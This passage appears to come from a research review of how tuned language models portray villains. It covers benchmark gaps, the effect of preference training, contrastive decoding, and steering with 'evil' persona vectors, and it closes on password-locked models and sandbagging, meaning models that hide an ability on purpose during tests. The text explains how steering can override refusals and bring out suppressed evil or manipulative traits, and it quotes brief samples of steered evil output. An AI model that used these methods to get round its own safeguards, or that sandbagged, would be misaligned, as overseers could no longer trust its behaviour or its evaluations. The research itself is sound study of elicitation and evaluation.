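The study used 211 character profiles. For 109 of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised fan-written pages about characters from well-known films, series, anime and games. It drew the other 102 from stories that another model made up. Each profile has about 600 words and the same 28 fields, such as age, temperament, relationships, goals, moral principles and control of emotions. GPT-4o rated each character's morality from 1 to 10, and those rated 5 or below counted as immoral, which gave 106 moral characters and 105 immoral ones. On a sample of 40, these labels matched the majority view of three graduate students 90% of the time. The immoral group is broad, since the cut-off puts selfish antiheroes and mass murderers together.

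Five open-weight models played the characters in two benchmarks. In PersonaGym, the character answers one interview question, and a judge rates the answer from 1 to 5 on five criteria. In CoSER, which draws on the same collection of book scenes as Moral RolePlay, three characters talk for up to 18 turns and one model plays them all. Jun and colleagues used CoSER's procedure with their own characters and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the opening situations. GPT-4o then listed the faults in each scene and rated their severity, which produced scores for character fidelity, story quality and human-likeness. A scene counted as immoral if at least two of its three characters were, so the CoSER scores for "immoral characters" can include one character per scene who is not immoral.

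### How large the gap is

On CoSER, every model scored lower in the immoral scenes than in the moral ones, by 5.89 to 9.22 points, or between a sixth and a quarter.

| Model | Overall, moral | Overall, immoral | Gap | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.88 | 18.88 | 6.00 | 11.39 | 6.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.06 | 29.66 | 8.40 | 23.53 | 13.41 |
| Mistral-Small | 35.04 | 29.15 | 5.89 | 27.12 | 15.78 |
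| OLMo-3.1-32B | 26.81 | 20.28 | 6.53 | 15.24 | 7.58 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 44.82 | 35.60 | 9.22 | 32.78 | 25.73 |

It made little difference whether a character was famous or invented, or whether the profile was a list of fields or a page of prose, but the choice of model mattered a great deal. DeepSeek played immoral characters more faithfully than three of the other models played moral ones, so a user who wants a better villain may gain more from switching to a stronger model than from removing whatever limits a weaker one.

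The PersonaGym results are weak further evidence, even though they show gaps of 0.20 to 0.35 between moral and immoral characters. One of the five criteria, "toxicity control", lowers the mark for toxic language. Qwen3-8B's immoral characters scored 1.88 points lower on it than its moral ones, which is enough to produce that model's entire gap. On the other four criteria, no model's moral and immoral characters differed by more than 0.14. A villain who insults the interviewer therefore loses marks on this test even if the model plays him well.

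Jun and colleagues also sorted the characters by each field of the profile separately. CoSER scores fell steeply as a scene gained characters with immoral goals or principles, but hardly changed with traits such as extraversion. A model can apparently make the courtier sociable or reserved, but has more trouble making him want something immoral. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *RoleCDE*, where they gave role-playing models dilemmas in which the character's values conflict with ordinary morality. The models systematically made the moral choice even when the prompt spelled out the role, and making the dilemmas harder changed little. If the models had just been bad at working out what the character would do, harder dilemmas should have produced more mistakes. But choosing an option takes much less skill than writing the scene that follows.

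### Turning heroes into villains and back

The moral and immoral characters in the study are different people in different stories, so something other than morality might explain the gap. To check, Jun and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the moral profiles as immoral ones and the reverse. The character kept his name, age, gender, origin and appearance, and the new profile had to match the old one in length, detail and style. Two models then played the rewritten characters on CoSER:

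| Model | Moral, original | Made immoral | Immoral, original | Made moral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 38.06 | 15.89 | 29.66 | 33.13 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 44.82 | 24.93 | 35.60 | 37.39 |

Both kinds of rewrite moved the scores in the direction the researchers expected, but by very different amounts. Making characters immoral lowered Qwen's score by 22.17 points, while making characters moral raised it by only 3.47. For DeepSeek, the figures were 19.89 and 1.79. If morality were the only thing that changed, the two numbers for each model should be roughly equal.

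One explanation is that rewriting does some damage of its own. Let m be the cost of being immoral and c the cost of any rewrite. Making a character immoral then costs m + c, and making one moral gains m − c. For Qwen,

m + c = 22.17 and m − c = 3.47, so m = 12.82 and c = 9.35

The same calculation for DeepSeek gives m = 10.84 and c = 9.05. The value of c is nearly the same for both models, which is encouraging, although a rewrite need not do equal damage in each direction. If it does, the effect of immorality is somewhat larger than the original gaps of 8.40 and 9.22. That would make sense, since the rewritten villains are immoral throughout and the original ones often have some virtues.

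The cause of the damage is less clear. Attaching a beloved hero's name to a murderer's ambitions may confuse a model that knows the hero. However, scores changed by only about a point when the researchers swapped names, ages and appearances between famous and invented characters, though they had paired characters with similar profiles. Haiku, itself a tuned model, may also write cruder villains than those on the fan-written pages, in which case Qwen and DeepSeek had a worse profile to work from whenever they played a hero turned villain.

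The researchers also rewrote single fields of the profiles. Giving an otherwise moral profile an immoral goal lowered Qwen's score by 12.11 points and DeepSeek's by 14.70, while giving an immoral profile a moral goal raised their scores by 0.33 and 1.15. They regard this as the cleaner experiment because everything else stays the same, but the change can make a profile inconsistent. If a profile describes a gentle, scrupulous courtier whose only aim is to ruin a widow, anything the model writes will contradict part of it, and a judge looking for contradictions will find one.

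### One model before and after preference training

Claude and GLM differ in size, training text, design and much else besides safety training, so comparing their villains cannot isolate the effect of that training. Jun and colleagues avoided most of these differences by testing three saved versions of one model, OLMo-3.1-32B. The first had been through supervised fine-tuning. The second had also been through direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. The third had been through both, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

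| Version of OLMo | Fidelity, moral | Fidelity, immoral | Human-likeness, moral | Human-likeness, immoral | Story, moral | Story, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 15.88 | 13.44 | 10.78 | 6.02 | 32.45 | 26.66 |
| After preference training | 16.67 | 7.01 | 13.53 | 6.32 | 46.08 | 39.95 |
| After reinforcement learning | 15.24 | 7.58 | 15.47 | 10.56 | 49.71 | 42.72 |

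Between the first two versions, fidelity fell by 6.43 points for immoral characters and rose by 0.79 for moral ones, while story quality rose by more than 13 points in both groups. The characters, the judge and the underlying network were the same, so preference training is by far the most likely cause of both the drop in fidelity and the better stories. The moral characters serve as a control, because if the training had made OLMo worse at following profiles in general, their fidelity would have fallen too.

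In the overall scores, more than half of the gap between heroes and villains existed before preference training. The gap in fidelity alone was 2.44 points at the first stage, which was not statistically significant, and grew to 9.66, so at most about a quarter of it existed beforehand. The earlier part of the overall gap was mainly in human-likeness and story quality, where preference training changed the gap much less. Later training on mathematics and code made the characters more human but did little to restore the villains' fidelity.

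The comparison covers only one model, whose first version had already learned from sample replies, which may have softened its villains before anyone measured them. The comparison also can't show whether OLMo lost fidelity because preference training damaged its ability to play the villain or only made it unlikely to do so. Distinguishing these explanations requires trying to get a faithful villain from OLMo without training it further.

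### How the method picks a word

A model's next-word probabilities start out as scores, one for each candidate. The software raises e to the power of each score and scales the results to add up to 1. Contrastive decoding runs the model twice on the same story so far, with two different prompts, and combines the scores:

new = pos + a(pos − neg)

Here pos is a word's score under the prompt the tester wants the model to follow, neg is its score under a comparison prompt, and a sets the strength. At a = 0 the model writes as usual. Otherwise, each word's usual probability p(pos) is multiplied by [p(pos)/p(neg)]ᵃ, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. This favors words that the wanted prompt makes more likely than the comparison prompt does.

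Take the courtier at the widow's side, with the full profile as the wanted prompt and a cleaned-up profile as the comparison. The sentence so far is "He takes her hand and", and a = 1:

| Next word | Score with full profile | Score with cleaned-up profile | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| reassures | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| flatters | 1.5 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

"Reassures" suits a kind courtier slightly better than a wicked one, so its score falls from 2.0 to 1.8. "Flatters" is mainly a wicked courtier's word, so its score rises from 1.5 to 2.7. If these were the only two candidates, the chance of "flatters" would rise from 38% to 71%.

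The tester supplies no prose, so the preference for "flatters" comes from the model's own scores. If those scores were the same for both courtiers, pos and neg would be equal and the formula would change nothing. An improvement is therefore fairly good evidence that the model already connected the profile with the right words. The method still helps the model considerably, because it repeats a small push over several hundred words, and the total effect has no limit like the one on best-of-n sampling.

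The formula also doesn't separate cunning from menace. If the word "sneers" is added to the example with scores of 0.8 and −1.2, its new score is 2.8, higher than that of "flatters", and the courtier becomes the loud villain that the brief was meant to avoid. Even a word that makes no sense can get the highest score if it makes less sense under the comparison prompt, since scores of −3 and −9 combine to +3.

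*Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the formula that Jun's group adopted, and used it to move models away from their assistant manner in general. Its comparison prompt was a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". In one test, Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of the problems when told to play a student who is bad at mathematics. With the formula applied, it solved 31.5% at a = 1 and 11% at a = 2. The model could play a weak student all along, but its training to be correct overrode the instruction. Getting sums wrong takes little skill, however, so the result shows that the method can overcome a default, but not whether it can bring out a difficult performance.

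Their other results show how the method can overdo a role. They told Llama-3.1-8B to answer only questions in one field, such as medicine, and to refuse the rest. At a = 1, it refused 61% of off-topic questions, up from 18%, but accepted only 73% of legitimate ones, down from 99%. At a = 2, it accepted only 44%. Dong and colleagues describe acceptance as stable, which these figures contradict. Using the method on a villain could similarly make him villainous in every line, when the courtier needs to sound innocent in most of his.

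### Taking the villainy out of the comparison profile

Jun and colleagues used a narrower contrast. Their wanted prompt contains the character's full profile, and the comparison prompt contains the same profile without the fields that a separate program, MoralBERT, classifies as immoral. If fewer than six moral fields remain, not counting the name and other personal details, the researchers put back some fields that had made little difference to the scores, so that the comparison prompt still describes a person. They used a = 1.

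The paper's example is Professor Moriarty, Sherlock Holmes's enemy. His goal, a criminal empire covering London, counts as immoral, so the comparison profile omits it. His "exceptional emotional control" counts as moral and stays. Because both prompts contain it, its effect mostly cancels out, and the decoding strengthens Moriarty's ambition but not his composure, though a schemer needs both. Similarly, it would strengthen the courtier's wish for the widow's trust but not the self-control that stops him showing it.

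The method runs the model twice for each word and needs the scores of all the candidate words, so in practice it requires an open-weight model. It adjusts only those output scores, not the internal activations that steering changes.

### What came back and what did not

The researchers tried the method on Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small. In the table, each cell gives the CoSER score before and after.

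| | Qwen3-8B, moral | Qwen3-8B, immoral | Mistral-Small, moral | Mistral-Small, immoral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character fidelity | 11.39 → 13.91 | 6.39 → 14.38 | 27.12 → 26.22 | 15.78 → 24.38 |
| Human-likeness | 14.53 → 18.24 | 8.55 → 11.39 | 20.27 → 21.01 | 17.85 → 18.37 |
| Story quality | 48.72 → 49.06 | 41.71 → 41.95 | 57.74 → 55.71 | 53.82 → 53.52 |
| Overall | 24.88 → 27.07 | 18.88 → 22.57 | 35.04 → 34.31 | 29.15 → 32.09 |

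Fidelity for immoral characters more than doubled in Qwen and rose by over half in Mistral, without any training. An instruction to stay in character did little. This supports the doubt about Yi and colleagues' actor prompt, since a model may not write a more faithful villain when asked to commit to the role, even if it is able to.

Some of Qwen's improvement probably isn't specific to villains. Its moral characters also gained 2.52 points of fidelity, and Dong and colleagues found that at a = 1 the same formula made all five of their models better at following instructions about length and format, by about 1 to 8.5 points. Mistral gives clearer evidence of an effect specific to villains, because its immoral characters gained 8.60 points while its moral ones lost 0.90. A tester could check for a general effect with the loyal friend who hides the murder to protect the widow. If removing his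 goal from the comparison profile improves his portrayal as much as the same change improves the courtier's, the method helps the model attend to goals of any kind.

The overall gap between moral and immoral scenes shrank from 6.00 to 4.50 points in Qwen and from 5.89 to 2.22 in Mistral. Qwen's remaining gap is entirely in human-likeness and story quality, where the gaps widened slightly because the moral scenes improved more. Story quality in the immoral scenes hardly changed in either model. If training had suppressed a complete ability to write villains, one might expect a more faithful villain to come with a better story. Contrastive decoding seems to have restored the character's values and aims, but not the skill of building a scene around them. The method may be too crude to restore that skill, because it adjusts one word at a time and a deception has to be planned in advance.

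Qwen's immoral characters now match its moral ones at around 14 points, but closing this fidelity gap doesn't mean that its villains are convincing. DeepSeek's immoral characters scored 25.73 without contrastive decoding.

Jun and colleagues warn that the risk of misuse grows as the decoding makes immoral characters more faithful to their profiles. They check safety one utterance at a time, so they can't detect the gradual persuasion that a good manipulator uses over a long conversation.

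### Does the judge favour one kind of villain?

All the CoSER scores come from GPT-4o, a tuned model that might mark scenes down for being immoral. Jun and colleagues defend its use by noting that both benchmarks agreed well with human judgement in their original studies, and by collecting human ratings of their own.

The earlier validation is of limited use. According to the summary in *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026), people and the model judge broadly agreed on the ranking of role-playing models, and both put the same model first. But a judge could rank models correctly and still score every model's villains unfairly. CoSER's judge also normally has the book's dialogue for comparison, and the newly invented scenes have none.

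The results themselves provide a better defence. The fidelity scores GPT-4o gave immoral characters fell after preference training and rose when the decoding made the characters darker. A bias against villains might exaggerate the gap between moral and immoral scenes, but it can't easily explain those two changes, because it should favour softened villains over darker ones.

The opposite bias, in favour of contrastive decoding, is harder to dismiss. The judge compares the character with a written profile, and contrastive decoding makes words connected with the immoral parts of that profile more likely. A courtier who remarks on how useful the widow's trust will be matches his profile perfectly but ruins the scene. A judge that counts mismatches with the profile may still score the line well.

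The human ratings are too limited to settle this. Three people rated a fifth of the characters on a five-point scale, with one rater per sample and a single score for fidelity and dialogue together. The guidelines told raters not to reward or punish a character's morals. The raters still scored immoral characters lower than moral ones, by 0.50 points in Qwen and 0.24 in Mistral. With contrastive decoding, Qwen's immoral characters improved clearly, from 2.69 to 3.25, though its moral ones also rose by 0.37. Mistral's immoral characters rose only from 3.39 to 3.47, which could be chance with so few raters, whereas GPT-4o's fidelity scores for Mistral rose by more than half. Either the combined human score hid the improvement, or GPT-4o's scores reflected something that human readers barely noticed.

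## Activation steering: adding a villainous trait from inside

Activation steering makes the same adjustment to a model's internal calculations at every word. Contrastive decoding acts later, on the next-word scores those calculations produce. In practice, both methods require an open-weight model.

### How to make a steering vector

As a model reads and writes, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activation, which later layers use to work out what comes next. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the usual way to find a direction in these numbers for a trait such as evil:

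1. Write instructions that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite, and have the model answer the same questions under both.
2. Have a judge score each reply for the trait and for coherence, and throw out the replies that fail.
3. At one layer, average the activations over the tokens of each remaining reply, and then over all the replies of each kind.
4. Subtract one average from the other.

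In symbols,

v = (mean activation on replies with the trait) − (mean activation on the other replies)

and while the model writes, the tester replaces each activation h at that layer with

h' = h + a v

where a sets the strength. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. If the evil replies average (5, 2) and the others (1, 1), then v is (4, 1). With a = 0.5, an activation of (2, 3) becomes (4, 3.5).

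Both sets of replies answer the same questions, so much of what they have in common cancels out. Any consistent difference between them ends up in v, including differences the tester didn't want. If the model writes all its evil replies as shouting, as it tends to do with villains, v will point towards shouting as well as evil.

Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed this method in 2025 for traits including evil and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). They called the results "persona vectors".

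### The assistant axis

A tester could also push the model away from being an assistant, without naming any trait. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They subtracted the average of all the roles from the activation of the model's ordinary assistant character. The result, the assistant axis, measures how far a model is from that character.

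The test of the axis used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, which models usually play while still calling themselves an AI. Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to take on the role completely. When Qwen 3 32B was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally named the company that built it. After steering, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write theatrical prose that was mystical and poetic.

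None of the 50 roles was a villain, but the result supports the idea that a tuned model can take on another persona but tends not to, and that simple steering can overcome this. It is less clear that steering would help with the courtier. The traits closest to the default assistant include "calm" in Gemma and "strategic", "patient" and "diplomatic" in Llama, all of which he needs. "Dramatic" is at the far end of the axis in Qwen. Steering away from the assistant may therefore remove the courtier's self-control along with his kindness.

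Lu and colleagues found that "angel" and "demon" are about equally far from the assistant, so the axis doesn't run from good to evil either. However, a model playing the demon gave more harmful answers afterwards. Steering away from the assistant makes it easier for a model to play a villain, but the prompt still has to specify one.

### Natural, steerable and intractable traits

Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to make persona vectors for 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. A judge scored each trait from 0 to 100. Let B be the average score without steering, and Δ the average gain when a goes from 0 to 2.5. They sorted the traits into three classes:

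| Class | Without steering | Gain from steering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | B at least 70 | Δ at most 10 |
| Steerable | B below 70 | Δ at least 10, with scores tending to rise with strength |
| Intractable | B below 70 | Δ at most 10, or no usable vector |

Qwen3-8B had 24 natural traits, 28 steerable ones and 1 intractable one. Its natural traits included empathy and patience with children, and its steerable ones included evil. By the standard of this test, Qwen3-8B has a suppressed tendency towards evil that steering can bring out.

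The cut-offs are rough, and moving the Δ cut-off to 5 or 15 reclassifies up to ten traits per model. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, graded its own replies in half of the study. Zeng and colleagues did not test random vectors for comparison, so some of the gains could come from disturbing the model in any direction.

### When the model refuses to write the examples

The recipe failed for evil in gpt-oss-20b at the first step because the model refused to write the sample replies whenever the word "evil" appeared in the instructions. Without evil replies, there was no average to subtract from, so the recipe could not produce a vector.

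Zeng and colleagues class evil as intractable in this model, the same label they give to a trait that a sound vector fails to strengthen. For a tester, these are very different results. If a sound vector has no effect at any strength, that is some evidence that the model lacks the trait, or at least that this method can't reach it. If there is no vector, the tester has measured only the model's unwillingness to write examples. A summary that says only "steering did not produce a villain" makes that unwillingness look like inability.

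The appearance was misleading in this case. Steering gpt-oss-20b with a direction taken from a related model partly restored the trait, although the model's reasoning still contained refusals.

The same problem could affect the courtier in a less obvious way. Suppose the tester asks a model for 100 replies in the voice of a cunning man and gets 30 refusals, 50 characters who bluster, 15 who repent and 5 who are cunning. If the judge checks only for wickedness, it passes the blustering replies, and v comes to represent mostly bluster. Adding v then makes the courtier even louder. The tester concludes that the model can't write cunning, but the vector contains the softening and coarsening that the test was meant to bypass.

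It helps to read the sample replies before computing anything, and to report how many survived the filter. The tester can also choose a trait closer to what the scene needs. For example, a model is unlikely to refuse to write the loyal friend who hides the murder to protect the widow. Subtracting the activations for replies in which he blurts out the secret from those for replies in which he keeps it gracefully would give a vector for composed concealment. If adding that vector makes the courtier more composed, the model could already write concealment but was not doing so for villains.

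### When the evil direction forms

If pre-training creates the evil direction and post-training only makes it less active, weak villains are more likely to result from suppression than from inability. Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the direction in 17 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. Jun and colleagues found that preference training made a larger, related model portray immoral characters less faithfully.

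Base models don't follow instructions reliably, so the researchers described a character called Alex as either cruel or kind and had the model continue sentences such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". The model's earliest version wrote too incoherently to use, and the next showed no evil. The method worked by 12.6 billion tokens, about 0.2% of the way through pre-training, and adding the vector to that version raised its evil score by 9.7 points out of 100.

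These early vectors have little effect on the finished chat model, though the researchers stress that they still steer it. The vector extracted after 12.6 billion tokens raised the finished model's evil score by 0.09 points, while the one from the end of pre-training raised it by 11.3. The first effect is statistically significant but too small for a reader to notice. The earliest vectors also point in a rather different direction from the final one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 an unrelated one). A crude representation of evil seems to form almost at the start of pre-training and to keep changing for trillions of tokens.

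The vector from the end of pre-training is the relevant one for suppression because it comes from a model that had never been trained as an assistant, yet it still works on the assistant. So post-training can't have erased the direction, though it did weaken the effect. When the researchers made a new vector at each stage and applied it to the model from that stage, the evil score rose by 32.3 points after supervised fine-tuning but by only 17.2 after preference training. This agrees with Jun and colleagues that preference training does the most to suppress villainous traits.

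### What the steered text is like

The paper includes samples of the steered text, so readers can judge it as fiction. It would be unfair to expect a whole scene, because the samples come from a small base model and stop after 64 tokens, but they do show what kind of text gets a high evil score.

One sample continues a sentence about Alex taking revenge on someone who hurt him. It describes him as a perfect psychopath who enjoys torture and murder and feels no remorse. The judge gave it 94.8 for evil and 88.7 for coherence. As fiction, it is only a character note, and a poor one, because Alex does nothing and wants nothing in particular. In another sample, which scored 90.1, a man discovers a flaw in a system and immediately longs to "wreak havoc on the entire world" with a button. The sample includes no reason for this desire.

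In a third sample, the prompt has Alex advise someone on how to influence people without their knowledge, which is what the courtier does. The steered model answers, "Kill them." That answer scored 90.9 for evil and 18.8 for coherence.

The best of them is a conversation in which Peter has noticed confidential files open on a colleague's laptop, and Alex cheerfully tells him to log in as the colleague. Peter asks if Alex is insane, and Alex says that nobody will ever know. The scene has two distinct voices, a real temptation and some comic energy. But Alex reveals what he is in his first line, so he deceives neither Peter nor the reader.

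The most convincing villainy in the paper is in one of the sample dialogues that the researchers prepared for the prompts. GPT-5.1 helped draft these dialogues, and people then edited them. In this one, a colleague keeps anxiously asking whether everything is all right, and Alex advises, "Keep your answers short and cold so they stay nervous". Alex knows what he wants, knows how the victim will react and is willing to wait, and none of the steered samples shows all three traits.

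### A high evil score is not a convincing antagonist

Part of the difference comes from the judge's instructions, which are to rate how strongly a passage displays the trait, from absent to strongly present. A good deceiver hides the trait most of the time. The courtier's line "You did all that could be done for him, madam" would score close to zero for evil on its own, although it may be the most sinister thing he says. If a tester scores a scene speech by speech and picks the steering strength with the highest average, the result will be a villain who is evil in every speech and too obvious to deceive the widow.

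Steering, like contrastive decoding, pushes in the same direction throughout the scene, so the vector affects the courtier's condolences as much as his intentions. One remedy would be to steer the model only while it drafts his private plan, then have it write the visit from that plan without steering. If the visit improves, the model could already write his manners but had failed to supply his motive. If the plan is good and he still gives himself away, the model's difficulty is in writing the scene.

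Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report evidence for the same conclusion in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They recorded which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B chose as its ordinary helpful self, over thousands of tasks, and found a direction in its activations that predicts these preferences. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, steering along this direction could make the persona more evil. Without the persona, the same steering made no measurable difference to how evil the model was. Since the direction came from a helpful assistant's preferences, the villainy must have come from the prompt and from what the model already knew about villains.

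In one case, Gemma refused to play the evil persona until the researchers steered it, and then it spoke like a stock theatrical villain. The refusal had hidden a modest ability to play a villain. This is only one example, and the persona was simply evil, so a more detailed brief might have produced a subtler character. Gilg and colleagues also found that the same direction can override refusals of harmful requests, so steering may have done little more than remove the refusal.

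### Adding charm to evil

If an evil vector alone produces a brute, the next step is to add a second vector for charm or flattery. Zeng and colleagues tested all 171 pairs of 19 general traits in Qwen3-8B, adding both vectors at full strength. In 64 pairs both traits stayed strong, and in 67 one trait dominated. In the other 40, both traits scored more than 20 points below what each had reached alone.

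The pairs that collapsed included evil with sycophancy and evil with sarcasm. The first is discouraging because the courtier, a flattering poisoner, needs roughly that combination. All 40 collapses involved two steerable traits. When one trait in a pair was natural, the worst outcome was that it drowned out the other, which would leave the courtier with good manners and no malice.

The collapse may say more about the dose than about the traits. Two vectors at full strength make a larger disturbance than one, and the pairs that collapsed tended to point in somewhat similar directions, so that their pushes added up. Averaging the vectors would be gentler. Pai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BILLY*, did this with vectors for personas such as a creative professional and an environmentalist:

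v = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

The average of the creative-professional and environmentalist vectors raised Qwen-2.5-7B's originality from 4.03 to 4.71 out of 5 on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Listing ideas is very different from writing a scene, and neither persona has to conceal the other. Still, the result suggests that a tester should try evil and flattery together, each at half strength, before deciding that a model can't combine them.

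### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Steering takes more work than writing a better prompt, and it isn't always more effective. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared the two on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The scores, out of 100, measure how strongly the replies displayed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 87.9 | 90.8 |
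| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception and manipulation | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Steering was slightly better for general dispositions and much worse for particular people. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply the facts that make someone a pirate or a physicist. A vector may make the courtier more deceitful, but the model still needs the brief for the facts about the poison and the physician.

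The gain for misaligned behaviour was under two points, and steering made replies much less coherent. Across all behaviours, coherence averaged 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Steered replies often wandered off the question, and a villain who can't follow a conversation can't manipulate anyone in it. Those averages may include steering strengths well beyond the best one, so careful steering should do less damage.

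Bas and Novak name fine-tuning as a third method but report no scores for it, so their results can't be used to rank all three. Fine-tuning may teach a model the skill the tester is looking for. A steering vector is one fixed list of a few thousand numbers, so it has little room for a new skill. If the model writes a better courtier when steered with a vector made from its own replies, that is stronger evidence that the ability was suppressed than the same improvement after training on novels.

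### Controls

Steering in any direction disturbs the model and may make it drop its usual habits, so the tester has to check whether the villain came from the particular vector or from the disturbance. Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, a study of sycophancy. They steered two models with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, measured how much this reduced each model's preference for the answer that agreed with the user, and then repeated the test with ten random vectors of the same size.

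On Gemma 2 27B, the role vectors lowered the preference by 0.52 to 0.71 on a logarithmic scale, while the random vectors lowered it by only 0.15 on average. On Qwen 3 32B, the role vectors lowered it by 1.70 to 2.27, but the random vectors also lowered it by 0.76, and their effects varied widely. Some of the effect on Qwen may therefore have had nothing to do with scepticism. A tester who had used only Qwen, without random vectors, would have overestimated the roles' effect.

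Moskvoretskii and colleagues added a stricter control. They took the same replies they had used to make each vector, shuffled the labels marking which ones showed the trait, and recomputed the vector. The shuffled vectors and random vectors had little effect, while the real vectors' effects were three to ten times larger.

For the courtier, ten random vectors are a reasonable start. If the villain vector were no better than a random one, it would still beat all ten by luck one time in eleven, or about 9%. With nineteen, that chance falls to 5%.

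The strength needs its own test. Bas and Novak found that a trait first grows with the strength of the push and then fades, while coherence declines all the way. When Kelkar and colleagues pushed Qwen hard towards a pacifist role, it repeated "the truth that is the truth" over and over. The tester should therefore try several strengths, score coherence separately from evil, and have people read the scenes. Invented results for the courtier might look like this:

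| Strength | Evil score | Coherence | Convincing courtiers in 40 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 92 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 32 | 90 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 58 | 81 | 6 |
| 0.3 | 77 | 60 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 64 | 31 | 0 |

Steering at a strength of 0.1 produces eleven good courtiers in 40 drafts, while 0.3 produces only one. A tester who chose the strength by its evil score would use 0.3 and conclude that steering doesn't help. If random vectors of the same size as the one used at 0.1 produce between one and four good courtiers, the steering vector has probably brought out an ability that the model seldom uses.

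Picking the best of five strengths also favours lucky results, so the tester should choose the strength on a different scene before trying it on the widow. Kelkar and colleagues chose theirs mostly on separate questions.

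## Checking the techniques on models whose hidden ability is known

If a tester has tried every technique and the courtier still confesses at the door, the model may lack the skill, or the techniques may have failed to bring it out. The tester can't judge which is more likely without knowing how often the techniques fail on models that have the skill. That rate can't be measured on an ordinary model, because nobody knows whether it could write a convincing courtier. Researchers therefore take a model with a known ability, hide the ability on purpose, and measure how much of it each technique brings back.

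### How a password lock works

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. Anyone without the password sees only the weak performance, but the researchers can enter the password to measure the hidden ability.

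Let L be the locked model's score, U its score with the password, and T its score after a technique that doesn't use the password. The share of the hidden ability that the technique recovers is

R = (T − L) / (U − L)

Suppose a model solves 10% of problems when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after the technique. The technique has recovered 40 of the 50 percentage points hidden by the lock, so R is 80%.

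Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. They also used a toy task that chained simple functions together.

### A few good examples usually restored the ability

The researchers then fine-tuned the locked models without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a single letter provides less information than a whole solution.

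Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password. Training on a subject that wasn't locked was much less effective. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, where "sandbagging" means hiding one's ability in a test. One correct demonstration from the affected test restored their locked models' full performance, while demonstrations from tests on which the models were already doing their best did not. Training the model on other schemers is therefore more likely to unlock the courtier than training it on novels without deceivers, which may miss an ability that is there.

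Taylor and colleagues also found that the same training sometimes improved models that had no lock, so a better score after fine-tuning does not prove that the model was holding back.

### Where fine-tuning failed

Poor demonstrations were the main problem. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, those models did better than Llama but often stayed far below their performance with the password, no matter how many answers were used.

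Of these tasks, explaining faults in code is the closest to prose, and training on good reference explanations still left a large gap. The locked model probably couldn't imitate them well, because the gap almost disappeared when the researchers trained the model instead on explanations by the strong model it had originally learned from. For the courtier, this suggests the model's own best draft may be a better demonstration than a page by a great novelist.

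The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise good answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability in code and fault-finding when the locked model's visible answers were good enough. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak model that it seldom produced a correct answer to reward. Similarly, if a model's courtier confesses in every draft, there would be no convincing villain to reward.

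*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* combined the two methods for cases where the supervisor is weaker than the model. Fine-tuning on the supervisor's mediocre answers broke the model's habit of underperforming, and reinforcement learning then improved its performance further. Together they recovered 88 to 99% of full performance, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit the supervisor's mistakes. A model trained to write villains could likewise learn to exploit a judge that overrates menace.

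### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared the main techniques on locked models in *The Elicitation Game*. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) report in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that, in those tests, prompting and fine-tuning could restore hidden ability but steering could not, and only fine-tuning worked for writing code.

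Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because of how it was done. Ordinary steering adds a fixed push to the activation h. They instead set its position along a direction v, of length 1, to the value t that it has in the unlocked model:

h' = h − (h · v)v + tv

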